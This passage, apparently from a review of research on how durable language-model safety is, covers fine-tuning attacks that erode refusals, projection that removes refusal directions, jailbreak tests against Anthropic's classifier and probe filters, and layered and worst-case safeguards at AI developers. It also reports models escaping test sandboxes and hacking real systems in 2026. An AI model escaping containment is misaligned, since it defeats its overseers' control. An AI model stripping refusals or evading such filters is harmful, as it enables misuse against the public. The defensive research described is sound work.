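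Post-training can therefore make a model look safe just by raising the probability of a few opening words. To check whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared the chat model's predictions with the base model's at each token of harmful answers. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. The researchers think the training data is partly responsible, because people rarely write examples in which an assistant starts a harmful answer and then stops, so the model gets little practice at stopping.

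Fine-tuning on harmless data may disturb those openings. Chat training makes a model assign very high probability to phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" at the start of its answers to ordinary requests, but the answers in a dataset of summaries or database queries usually have no such preamble. The usual loss is high when the model gives the correct words a low probability, so the first training steps change the opening words most. Qi and colleagues suspect that this change also affects the openings of refusals.

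The timing fits this explanation. Ten steps of training on summaries raised the chat model's attack success rate (ASR) from 1.5% to 22.1%, and more than 600 steps raised it only to 25.5%. Keeping the first ten steps small led to a final ASR of 3.8%, compared with 23.4% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

Fine-tuning on school mathematics damaged the chat model's safety much less than fine-tuning on summaries. Its attack success rate (ASR) was only 3.3% after training on GSM8K, the dataset that Maini's and Shang's teams both used. A good result on GSM8K may be weak evidence of how safe a model stays after training on other harmless data, and results also depend on how the fine-tuning begins.

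Qi and colleagues also tried to make post-training affect later parts of the reply. They wrote 256 examples in which the reply to a harmful request starts to comply and then turns into a refusal, and trained the chat model on these and ordinary conversations. After the same training on summaries, the new model's ASR was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original. Harmful fine-tuning still raised its ASR to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original.

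Post-trained safety can therefore withstand further training on harmless data much better than it usually does, without any change to pretraining. Neither outside test of SafeLM compared it with a model post-trained in this way, so the tests can show only that safety from pretraining lasts longer than safety from ordinary post-training.

### Masked or erased

A model that has stopped refusing may still have the means to refuse. Wang (2025) said in a conference talk, *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, that "post-training does not erase safety, it masks it". He used "post-training" to mean the later training that specializes a general model in reasoning or medicine.

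Li, Si and colleagues (2026) report the experiments behind the talk in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*. They tested two reasoning models with 7 billion and 8 billion weights, which gave harmful replies to between 29% and 45% of the requests in two test sets. Changing only the prompt restored much of the models' safe behavior. The most effective method lowered the rate of harmful replies on one set from 29% to 1% for both models, though their accuracy on GSM8K fell by 11 points.

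The researchers then pruned weights that ranked high for reasoning but not for safe answers. This made harmful replies much less common, while pruning a fifth of the weights at random made no difference. They conclude that the reasoning weights had been suppressing a safety mechanism that was still there.

The random control doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the targeted pruning deliberately spared the weights that mattered most for safe answers and the random pruning did not. A model without its reasoning weights may also write such poor answers that a judge marks them as harmless. The idea of a hidden original has a further problem, because models like these two did not start from safety-trained versions, as Li, Si and colleagues themselves point out. Whatever the pruning revealed must therefore have come from somewhere else, such as the pretraining text.

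Other evidence fits the masking account better. Wei's team found that fine-tuning could make a chat model stop refusing requests even when most of the weights responsible for refusal were frozen, which suggests that the fine-tuning bypassed the mechanism without destroying it.

The difference between masking and erasing safety matters most to a developer who wants to restore it. Until someone does, a model with masked safety is as dangerous to the public as a model with none. To restore it, Li, Si and colleagues trained a small number of added weights so that the model's activity on harmful requests resembled the pruned version's, while its activity on reasoning problems stayed the same. They report much better safety in four reasoning models and a medical one, with little loss of skill.

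### SafeLM after further training

Shang and colleagues compared SafeLM, a model given safety text throughout pretraining, with SmolLM2, a standard model of the same size and design. Both models received the same safety post-training and were then trained on the GSM8K math problems for one pass. The average attack success rate over four sets of harmful requests rose from 0.16% to 0.80% for SafeLM and from 2.58% to 14.16% for SmolLM2.

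SafeLM did far better in this test than in its makers' own, where its ASR after fine-tuning on GSM8K was 23.0% without Safe Beam Search. Shang and colleagues used the same four sets of requests and the same judge. They didn't use Safe Beam Search either, and took the most probable token at each step. The most likely reason for the difference is that they fine-tuned the models more gently, since the standard model was also much safer in their test than in Maini's (14.16% compared with 38.8%). SafeLM's ASR was lower than the standard model's in both tests, by about 41% in Maini's and 94% in Shang's.

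The researchers also replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful questions and answers. SafeLM's ASR was 23.2% when harmful examples made up 20% of the data and 40.8% when they made up 40%. The post-trained SmolLM2 reached 57.4% with only 10% harmful data. SafeLM's safety therefore wears off under harmful fine-tuning, but it seems to do so more slowly than SmolLM2's. These figures aren't comparable with the 0.80% because they come from different requests and a different judge.

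SafeLM was also much less capable than SmolLM2, averaging 27.4% on four tests of ordinary ability, compared with SmolLM2's 48.0%. Few people would choose such a model for its safety alone, so Shang and colleagues tried to transfer its safety to more capable models.

### Passing safety to another model

Their method is a form of distillation in which the student model learns from its own writing:

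1. The student writes a reply to a prompt taken from SafeLM's safety text.
2. SafeLM processes the reply and computes its own probabilities for each next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards SafeLM's.

At each token, the loss is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

KL(student, SafeLM) = sum over tokens v of p(v) × log(p(v)/q(v))

Here p is the student's probability and q is SafeLM's. Suppose the student has begun the email that imitates a neighbour's bank. It assigns 90% probability to continuing and 10% to stopping, while SafeLM assigns 20% and 80%. Counting only those two outcomes, the loss is about 1.15.

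The loss for the whole training run adds ordinary conversations to protect the student's ability:

L = 0.7 × L(distillation) + 0.3 × L(answers)

Without the second term, a 3-billion-parameter Llama student model lost almost four points of utility, and its attack success rate rose more during later fine-tuning.

The table gives the average ASR before and after fine-tuning on GSM8K, and the average score on the four ability tests, all as percentages.

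| Student | Safety training | ASR before | ASR after | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | Ordinary post-training | 2.6 | 14.2 | 48.0 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | Post-trained teacher, student's own replies | 1.8 | 15.8 | 48.1 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | SafeLM as teacher, SafeLM's replies | 0.3 | 15.5 | 46.5 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | SafeLM as teacher, student's own replies | 0.2 | 5.2 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3B | Ordinary post-training | 0.6 | 18.7 | 51.3 |
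| Llama 3B | SafeLM as teacher, student's own replies | 1.7 | 11.6 | 51.1 |
| Llama 8B | Ordinary post-training | 0.5 | 16.7 | 52.1 |
| Llama 8B | SafeLM as teacher, student's own replies | 0.4 | 11.9 | 54.5 |

The method worked best on SmolLM2, which ended with an ASR of 5.16% and a utility of 48.2%. The other SmolLM2 rows are useful controls. A student that learned from a post-trained teacher did no better than one with ordinary post-training, so distillation alone doesn't explain the gain. Learning from SafeLM's own replies didn't help either. (That version also computed the divergence in the opposite direction, so the choice of replies may not be the whole reason.)

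Shang and colleagues explain that a student model writing its own replies makes its own mistakes, which SafeLM can correct in the middle of an answer. SafeLM's replies would rarely include the first half of a fraudulent email, so a student that only reads them doesn't learn to stop partway through one. Qi's 256 examples are based on a very similar idea. Shang's team also measured how likely each model was to write certain harmful words partway through a text. Distillation on the student's own replies made those words much less likely, while ordinary post-training had little effect. The team showed only five words, chosen because SafeLM and the distilled student both suppressed them strongly, so this is more an illustration than a test.

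The gains were smaller for the Llama students, whose tokenizers split words differently from SafeLM's, so the researchers first had to match up the corresponding pieces of text. When they instead paired tokens by position, the 3-billion-weight student's ASR after fine-tuning was 23.6%, worse than with ordinary post-training.

Of the 4.8 points by which the larger Llama student's average improved, 4.5 came from one set of requests, called TDC, where distillation lowered its ASR from 28% to 10%. On another set, the distilled model was slightly worse, at 18% compared with 15%. All the published TDC results are multiples of 2%, which is consistent with a set of 50 requests, so chance could have affected the TDC comparison a good deal. The evidence that SafeLM's safety can pass to a much larger model from another family is therefore fairly weak.

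The SmolLM2 student inherited some resistance to harmless fine-tuning but little to harmful fine-tuning. On the test with mixed data, its attack success rate (ASR) was 21.4% after training on pure mathematics, compared with 38.4% for the post-trained version. With 10% harmful data, the rates were 51.0% and 57.4%. From 20% upwards, the two models were about equally unsafe, although SafeLM itself remained much safer.

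Shang and colleagues tried the method on two other problems. A model that answers questions about pictures had an ASR of 0% after ordinary safety training and 33.3% after further training on school science. With SafeLM as an additional teacher, the ASR rose only to 8.8%. In the other experiment, the teacher was a model from O'Brien's team that had never learned about certain biological hazards. Fine-tuning the student on GSM8K raised its score on questions about those hazards only from 31.3% to 32.0%. Other researchers had removed this knowledge from a different model after pretraining, and its score rose from 28.1% to 36.3%. That model had a higher average utility, at 56.9% compared with the student's 51.4%.

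These results complicate the case for safety pretraining because they show that late safety training doesn't have to be superficial. SmolLM2 had finished pretraining before it learned anything from SafeLM, and its safety still lasted better than usual. But SafeLM learned its own safety in pretraining, and late training may need a teacher that can correct the student in the middle of a harmful answer. SafeLM was the only safety-pretrained teacher available for these experiments.

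### Eighteen times as much text

Shang and colleagues describe SmolLM2 as SafeLM's standard counterpart and treat safety pretraining as a likely cause of SafeLM's lower ability. But Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) report in *SmolLM2* that their model was trained on about 11 trillion tokens, roughly 18 times SafeLM's 600 billion.

Maini and colleagues had found no loss of ability when they compared safety pretraining with their own control, a same-sized model trained on raw web text. The table combines their percentage scores with those from Shang's team. The bottom row gives the score expected from guessing.

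| Model | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | WinoGrande | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, tested by Shang's team | 49.6 | 45.8 | 31.8 | 64.9 | 48.0 |
| SafeLM, tested by Shang's team | 26.6 | 21.1 | 5.3 | 56.7 | 27.4 |
| Safety text, tested by Maini's team | 28.8 | 20.0 | 4.7 | 60.6 | 28.5 |
| Raw web text, tested by Maini's team | 27.4 | 18.8 | 7.0 | 57.5 | 27.7 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 23.8 |

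The two teams' findings are compatible. SafeLM is far weaker than SmolLM2, but so is the model that Maini's team trained on raw text without safety material. The gap of about 20 points between SafeLM and SmolLM2 therefore comes mostly from parts of the training other than the safety material.

SmolLM2's development supports this. After 6 trillion tokens, ten times SafeLM's total, it scored 29.6% on MMLU and 4.3% on GSM8K, close to SafeLM's scores. It reached 48.9% and 32.6% only at the end of training. The kind of text mattered as well as the amount, because Ben Allal and colleagues saved their best mathematical data, including a small share of problems based on GSM8K's training set, for the last trillion tokens.

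Part of the gap on MMLU may also reflect the format of the questions, so SafeLM may know more than its score indicates. Ben Allal and colleagues found that SmolLM2 needed very long training before it scored above chance when it had to give the letter of the right answer. In their early experiments, models of the same size scored 35.5% to 37.5% after only 350 billion tokens, presumably because those tests compared the probabilities of the written answers instead.

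The unequal training also weakens the comparison of safety. The length and content of a model's earlier training may affect how much later fine-tuning changes it. SmolLM2 had already trained on problems like those in GSM8K, so the same fine-tuning may have altered the two models by different amounts. Shang's figures can't show how much of the difference between 0.80% and 14.16% comes from the safety text.

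### Whether poor answers pass as safe ones

A weak model might score as safe because it answers badly. The judge in Shang's test labelled each reply as harmful or harmless, and a muddled reply to a request for a fraudulent email could easily count as harmless.

Low ability can't be the whole explanation. Maini's model trained on raw text was about as weak as SafeLM, yet it complied with far more harmful requests after fine-tuning on GSM8K. A model this weak can evidently write replies that a judge considers harmful, and SafeLM often did after harmful fine-tuning. Similarly, the SmolLM2 student matched the post-trained version in ability but had a much lower ASR.

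SafeLM's limited ability could still have made its safety advantage look larger than it is. Safety pretraining lowered the ASR far less in Maini's comparison of equally weak models than in Shang's comparison of a weak model with a strong one. The fine-tuning also differed between the two comparisons, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from ability.

Shang and colleagues could have reduced the doubt by measuring refusals of harmless requests and by testing utility after fine-tuning as well as before. A low ASR would be stronger evidence of safety if SafeLM still gave useful answers to harmless questions after fine-tuning. The most informative addition would be to put Maini's raw-text model through the same post-training and fine-tuning. That model matches SafeLM in size, training and ability, and it was available, since Agnihotri and colleagues had used it a year earlier.

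### Projection applied to SafeLM

Agnihotri and colleagues tested six of the models from Maini's project, each pretrained on a different mixture of text. They removed one direction from each model's activations and counted how many of 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests the model refused before and after. They did the same with SmolLM2 and three other open models. ChatGPT-5 judged whether each reply was a refusal.

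| Pretraining text | Effect of projection on refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | Refusals fell |
| Only the safest pages | Refusals fell |
| Safest and rewritten pages | Many refusals disappeared |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | A smaller effect |
| The same as the third row, with warning tags | Little change |
| Full recipe | The smallest change |

Before projection, the model trained on rewritten pages but without tags or refusal dialogues refused more harmful requests than any other. It was also among the models that projection damaged most, so a developer who looked only at the earlier result would have made a poor choice.

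This experiment had the control that Shang's lacked. The raw-text model lost refusals, and so did SmolLM2, which was trained for much longer, so the length of pretraining doesn't explain why the full recipe preserved them. Adding warning tags to the rewritten pages also seemed to protect refusals. The researchers don't mention using Safe Beam Search, so learning the tag may make the weights themselves more robust.

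However, the differences are uncertain. With 50 requests, the 95% margin of error on a refusal rate is as much as

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.14

or about 14 points either way. Each model answered the same requests before and after projection, which makes the comparison within a model somewhat more precise. Even so, a test of this size can separate a model that lost most of its refusals from one that lost almost none, but it can't reliably rank the models in between.

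Qwen3 lost no refusals, even though it wasn't trained on Maini's safety text. Llama 3.3 and GLM-4 both lost refusals, and Llama 3.3 lost more. Either Qwen3's developers achieved the same robustness by other means, or the projection didn't find Qwen3's refusal direction. If the projection missed it in Qwen3, it could also have missed it in the model trained with the full recipe.

The paper's description of its method gives some reason to suspect this. Agnihotri and colleagues write that they subtracted the average activity for each group of requests, harmful and harmless, before looking for the main direction of variation. This removes the difference between the averages, which Arditi's team had used to find refusal directions, so the remaining variation may have little to do with refusal. The direction must have captured something relevant in the models that stopped refusing, but a model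 that kept refusing may have done so only because its direction was poorly chosen.

The researchers also conclude that "refusal-only" training is easy to neutralise, but they didn't test this, because all their models trained on refusal dialogues were also trained on rewritten pages. In the closest comparison, adding refusal dialogues to the rewritten pages made the model more robust, which suggests the opposite.

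Their broader explanation is that combining several kinds of safety text spreads safety across the model's internal features. Removing a single direction can't establish that. Merchan's team found that what looks like spreading could partly be safety moving to other layers, and nobody has yet reported searching every layer of SafeLM.

The choice of judge could also have changed the results. ChatGPT-5 agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of ten requests given to all 20 versions of the models, but smaller models were unreliable judges. SmolLM2 and GLM-4, for instance, classified nearly all replies to harmful requests as refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5 had marked as compliance. A study that relied on either would have missed much of the damage.

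Agnihotri and colleagues measured how often the models refused, but did not test their knowledge, reasoning or mathematics. The models still responded to most harmless requests after projection, but the judge checked only whether a reply was a refusal, so a wrong or garbled answer counted the same as a good one. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether removing refusals interferes with other abilities. SafeLM's refusals may be harder to project out than an ordinary model's, but it is unknown whether removing them would also damage its other abilities.

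## What developers do with hosted and released models

Companies that offer language models to the public train safety into them, use separate filters, and add other safeguards. How many safeguards they can use depends on who holds the weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the safety research group FAR.AI, sorts safeguards into four kinds: limiting what a model is capable of, training it to refuse, controlling its inputs and outputs, and restricting who may use it. The developer of a hosted model can use all four, but only the first two stay with a model once its weights are public.

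### Layers around a hosted model

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, lists four layers: model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Alignment is trained into the weights, and the blocking safeguards act as a separate filter. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what a model can reach.

As a model moves towards release, OpenAI shifts its emphasis from sandboxing during research, to alignment testing and close monitoring when its own staff use the model, to protecting against misuse on a large scale once the public has access. It monitors most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

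OpenAI has used this approach for some time. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes stacking interventions "to create safety through redundancy", and Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported a plan for a "layered safety stack" alongside training models to respond safely to harmful requests. The layers provide less redundancy when they miss the same requests, as in the example of the trained model and the filter with overlapping errors.

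In the summer of 2026, models from several companies escaped internal test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems, as Johnson (2026) recounts in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. One of these incidents, in July, involved OpenAI and Hugging Face and showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, EconoTimes reports.

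A period without incidents is hard to interpret. If a harmful request leads to no harm, the model may have refused it, a filter may have blocked it, or the user may have lacked the skill to act on the answer. To find out what each safeguard contributes, a developer has to switch safeguards off and repeat the same attacks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published part of such a test.

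### Filters trained from written rules

Anthropic's filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, are mainly meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) began with a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted subjects in plain language. It permits explanations of school chemistry, for example, but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training wrote sample questions and answers of both kinds, which the researchers translated, rephrased and combined with known styles of attack. They then trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers.

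The answer classifier has to judge unfinished text, because users see each word as the model writes it. For an answer of T tokens, its loss is

L = λ × L(next token) + sum over t from 1 to T of −log p(correct label, given the first t tokens)

Each answer has a single label, harmful or harmless, so the classifier learns to predict from the opening whether the whole answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer when the predicted harm crosses a threshold. The training loss also includes the ordinary next-token loss, weighted by λ, which limits how much this training changes the classifier.

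The researchers invited 405 people to attack an early version, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to ten dangerous questions. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One attempt seemed to succeed, but it had benefited from an error in how the classifier was connected to the model, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the response.

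The version used in the long human test refused too many requests to be practical. A later version, for chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate on ordinary Claude traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. In automated tests using jailbreak attempts kept out of training, the model refused more than 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without.

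The rise from 14% to 95% is good evidence that the filter adds protection to a trained model. How much the training adds is unclear, because the researchers didn't report the same test with the filter around a model that had no safety training. Fewer than 5% of the attempts got past both layers, and the model alone refused 14%, so the filter alone would have missed at most about 19%, and perhaps no more than got past both. These were all jailbreak attempts, so the 14% doesn't indicate how often the model refuses plainly worded requests.

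### A cheaper filter that reads the model

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with its prompt, since an answer can look harmless on its own. The new classifier was harder to get past but took 50% more computing to run, so the researchers then screened every conversation with a classifier that needed less computing and sent only the suspicious ones to the new classifier.

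In the final version, a probe on the model's internal activity does the screening. This adds very little computation because the model has already produced that activity. For a model with 27 billion weights, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while an outside classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training the probe was difficult because the labels applied to whole conversations. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless chemistry questions, and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe to predict a 50% chance of harm throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by giving the loss at each token a weight of

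w(t) = exp(z(t)) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

Here z is the probe's score, averaged over 16 tokens, and a higher score means more likely harm. If a conversation had just two scores, 3 and −3, their weights would be 0.998 and 0.002. The probe can therefore give the opening of a harmful conversation a low score with almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large one.

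When the probe's score is high enough, the system calls in an outside classifier and combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe scores 1 and the classifier scores −3, the final score is −0.8, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a positive probe score. Over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% to the outside classifier.

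The table compares the four versions. An attack counts as a serious hole if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Computing cost (older filters = 100) | Serious holes per million attempts | Real queries refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073 |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038 |
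| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036 |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050 |

The figures for added computing are relative to the older filters, not to the model. If the older filters added about 24% to the model's computing, as Sharma's did, the newest version would add less than 1%. The added computing is therefore a weak objection to this kind of filter.

Cunningham and colleagues' final system refused 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.073% for their own version of the older filters. They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which makes the improvement look larger. Both intermediate versions refused fewer queries than the final one. The 0.05% includes any harmful queries that the system was right to refuse, so the share of harmless queries refused may be lower. Scientists may encounter more refusals than the average user, because an earlier probe flagged harmless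 scientific requests more often than the outside classifiers did.

Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final version over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious hole, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. The researchers describe this version as the most robust of the four, but one hole is too little evidence to rank it. The 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from about 0.1 to 28 holes per million attempts, which includes the older filters' rate of 18.7.

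The result of such a test also depends on who takes part. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version that had no probe, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Getting past a filter can also reduce the quality of the answers. Two attacks like those that worked against the older filters lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49.0%. The difference between these results worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could develop other attacks that do less damage to the model's abilities. By contrast, removing refusal from the weights of the largest chat models that Arditi and colleagues tested hardly changed their scores in knowledge and mathematics.

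### Holding back a model when its filters fall short

In a November 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson quotes him as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Amodei also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that this delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.

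The pause is strong evidence that Anthropic relies on separate filters to prevent misuse. If it trusted trained refusals alone, it wouldn't hold back a model because of weak filters. But the pause doesn't show that safety training is useless, or how much misuse the filters have prevented.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) links the two kinds of protection to different dangers. He says that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. He also says that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how carefully the developer trains it. On this view, even filters that stopped every dangerous request from a user would not make up for careless training.

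### Released models and the worst case

Anyone who runs a released model can leave out the filter, so the developer needs to know before release what the model could do without its refusals. Few developers seemed to be testing this in mid-2025. Dombrowski and colleagues found that Meta had reported assessing its Llama models for weapons risks but had not given methods or results. Alibaba had published a short safety test of Qwen-2.5, and DeepSeek had published none for its models. As far as the researchers knew, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tested its models with the safeguards removed.

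Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, the two areas tested. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" level of capability in both areas. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might slightly raise the biological capabilities available from open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

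This approach measures what the model can do when someone is actively trying to make it dangerous, so it does not depend on how long refusals last. That is a sensible precaution for a released model. But the estimate depends on how well the researchers bring out the model's abilities, and someone with better data or later methods might get more capability from the same weights.

The AI company Thinking Machines Lab also ran a worst-case fine-tuning study when it assessed two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes this study, internal tests, and reviews by four outside organisations. The internal tests covered dangerous knowledge, the ability to use it in realistic settings, and direct requests for harmful help. They also paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, using text, images and audio in 17 languages.

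Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the models treated vulnerable users. FAR.AI tested for dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines Lab concluded from these tests that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

That comparison doesn't establish that Inkling is safe. If existing open-weight models are already dangerous, a new one can be just as dangerous and still pass. A series of releases could also raise the total risk even if each one added little. The company acknowledges part of this problem, calling it "important but not sufficient" for a model to stay within existing levels of dangerous capability. It also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use, since people can customise it and give it pictures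 and sound. For more capable models, it proposes widening access in stages, for example through monitored access and hosted fine-tuning before a full release.

Thinking Machines Lab also wants to separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence, but it describes this as an open research question. It wants to know whether developers can reduce capabilities that depend on specialised knowledge, either by selecting pretraining data or by intervening after pretraining. O'Brien's filtered models are the best evidence so far that selecting pretraining data can work.

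### How the gap changes with model size

Dombrowski and colleagues measured how much danger safety training conceals in models from two families, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion weights. They define

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge that the model answers correctly. Compliance is the share of dangerous requests it answers from a separate open-ended set, which includes 283 about biological weapons. The safety gap is the model's effective dangerous capability without safeguards minus its effective dangerous capability with them.

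The safety gap widened as the models grew. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger Llama models scored higher on the biology questions and that compliance rose sharply in the versions without safeguards. The researchers tested the training part of their toolkit only on models with up to 70 billion weights, so the evidence is firmest up to that size.

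A larger model can have a wider gap because it knows more, even if its safety training is no easier to remove. Suppose two models both comply with 10% of dangerous requests with safeguards and 90% without. If the small model answers 40% of the knowledge questions correctly and the large one 80%, their gaps are 0.32 and 0.64, even though safety training had the same effect on both.

The measure is only a rough guide to real danger. A model that complied with 90% of requests but guessed every answer would still score about 0.23, because guessing gives 25% accuracy on the biology questions. Choosing the right answer from a list is also much easier than giving someone instructions that work. Dombrowski and colleagues use the two separate tests because they know of no benchmark that pairs realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and publishing one could be a security risk.
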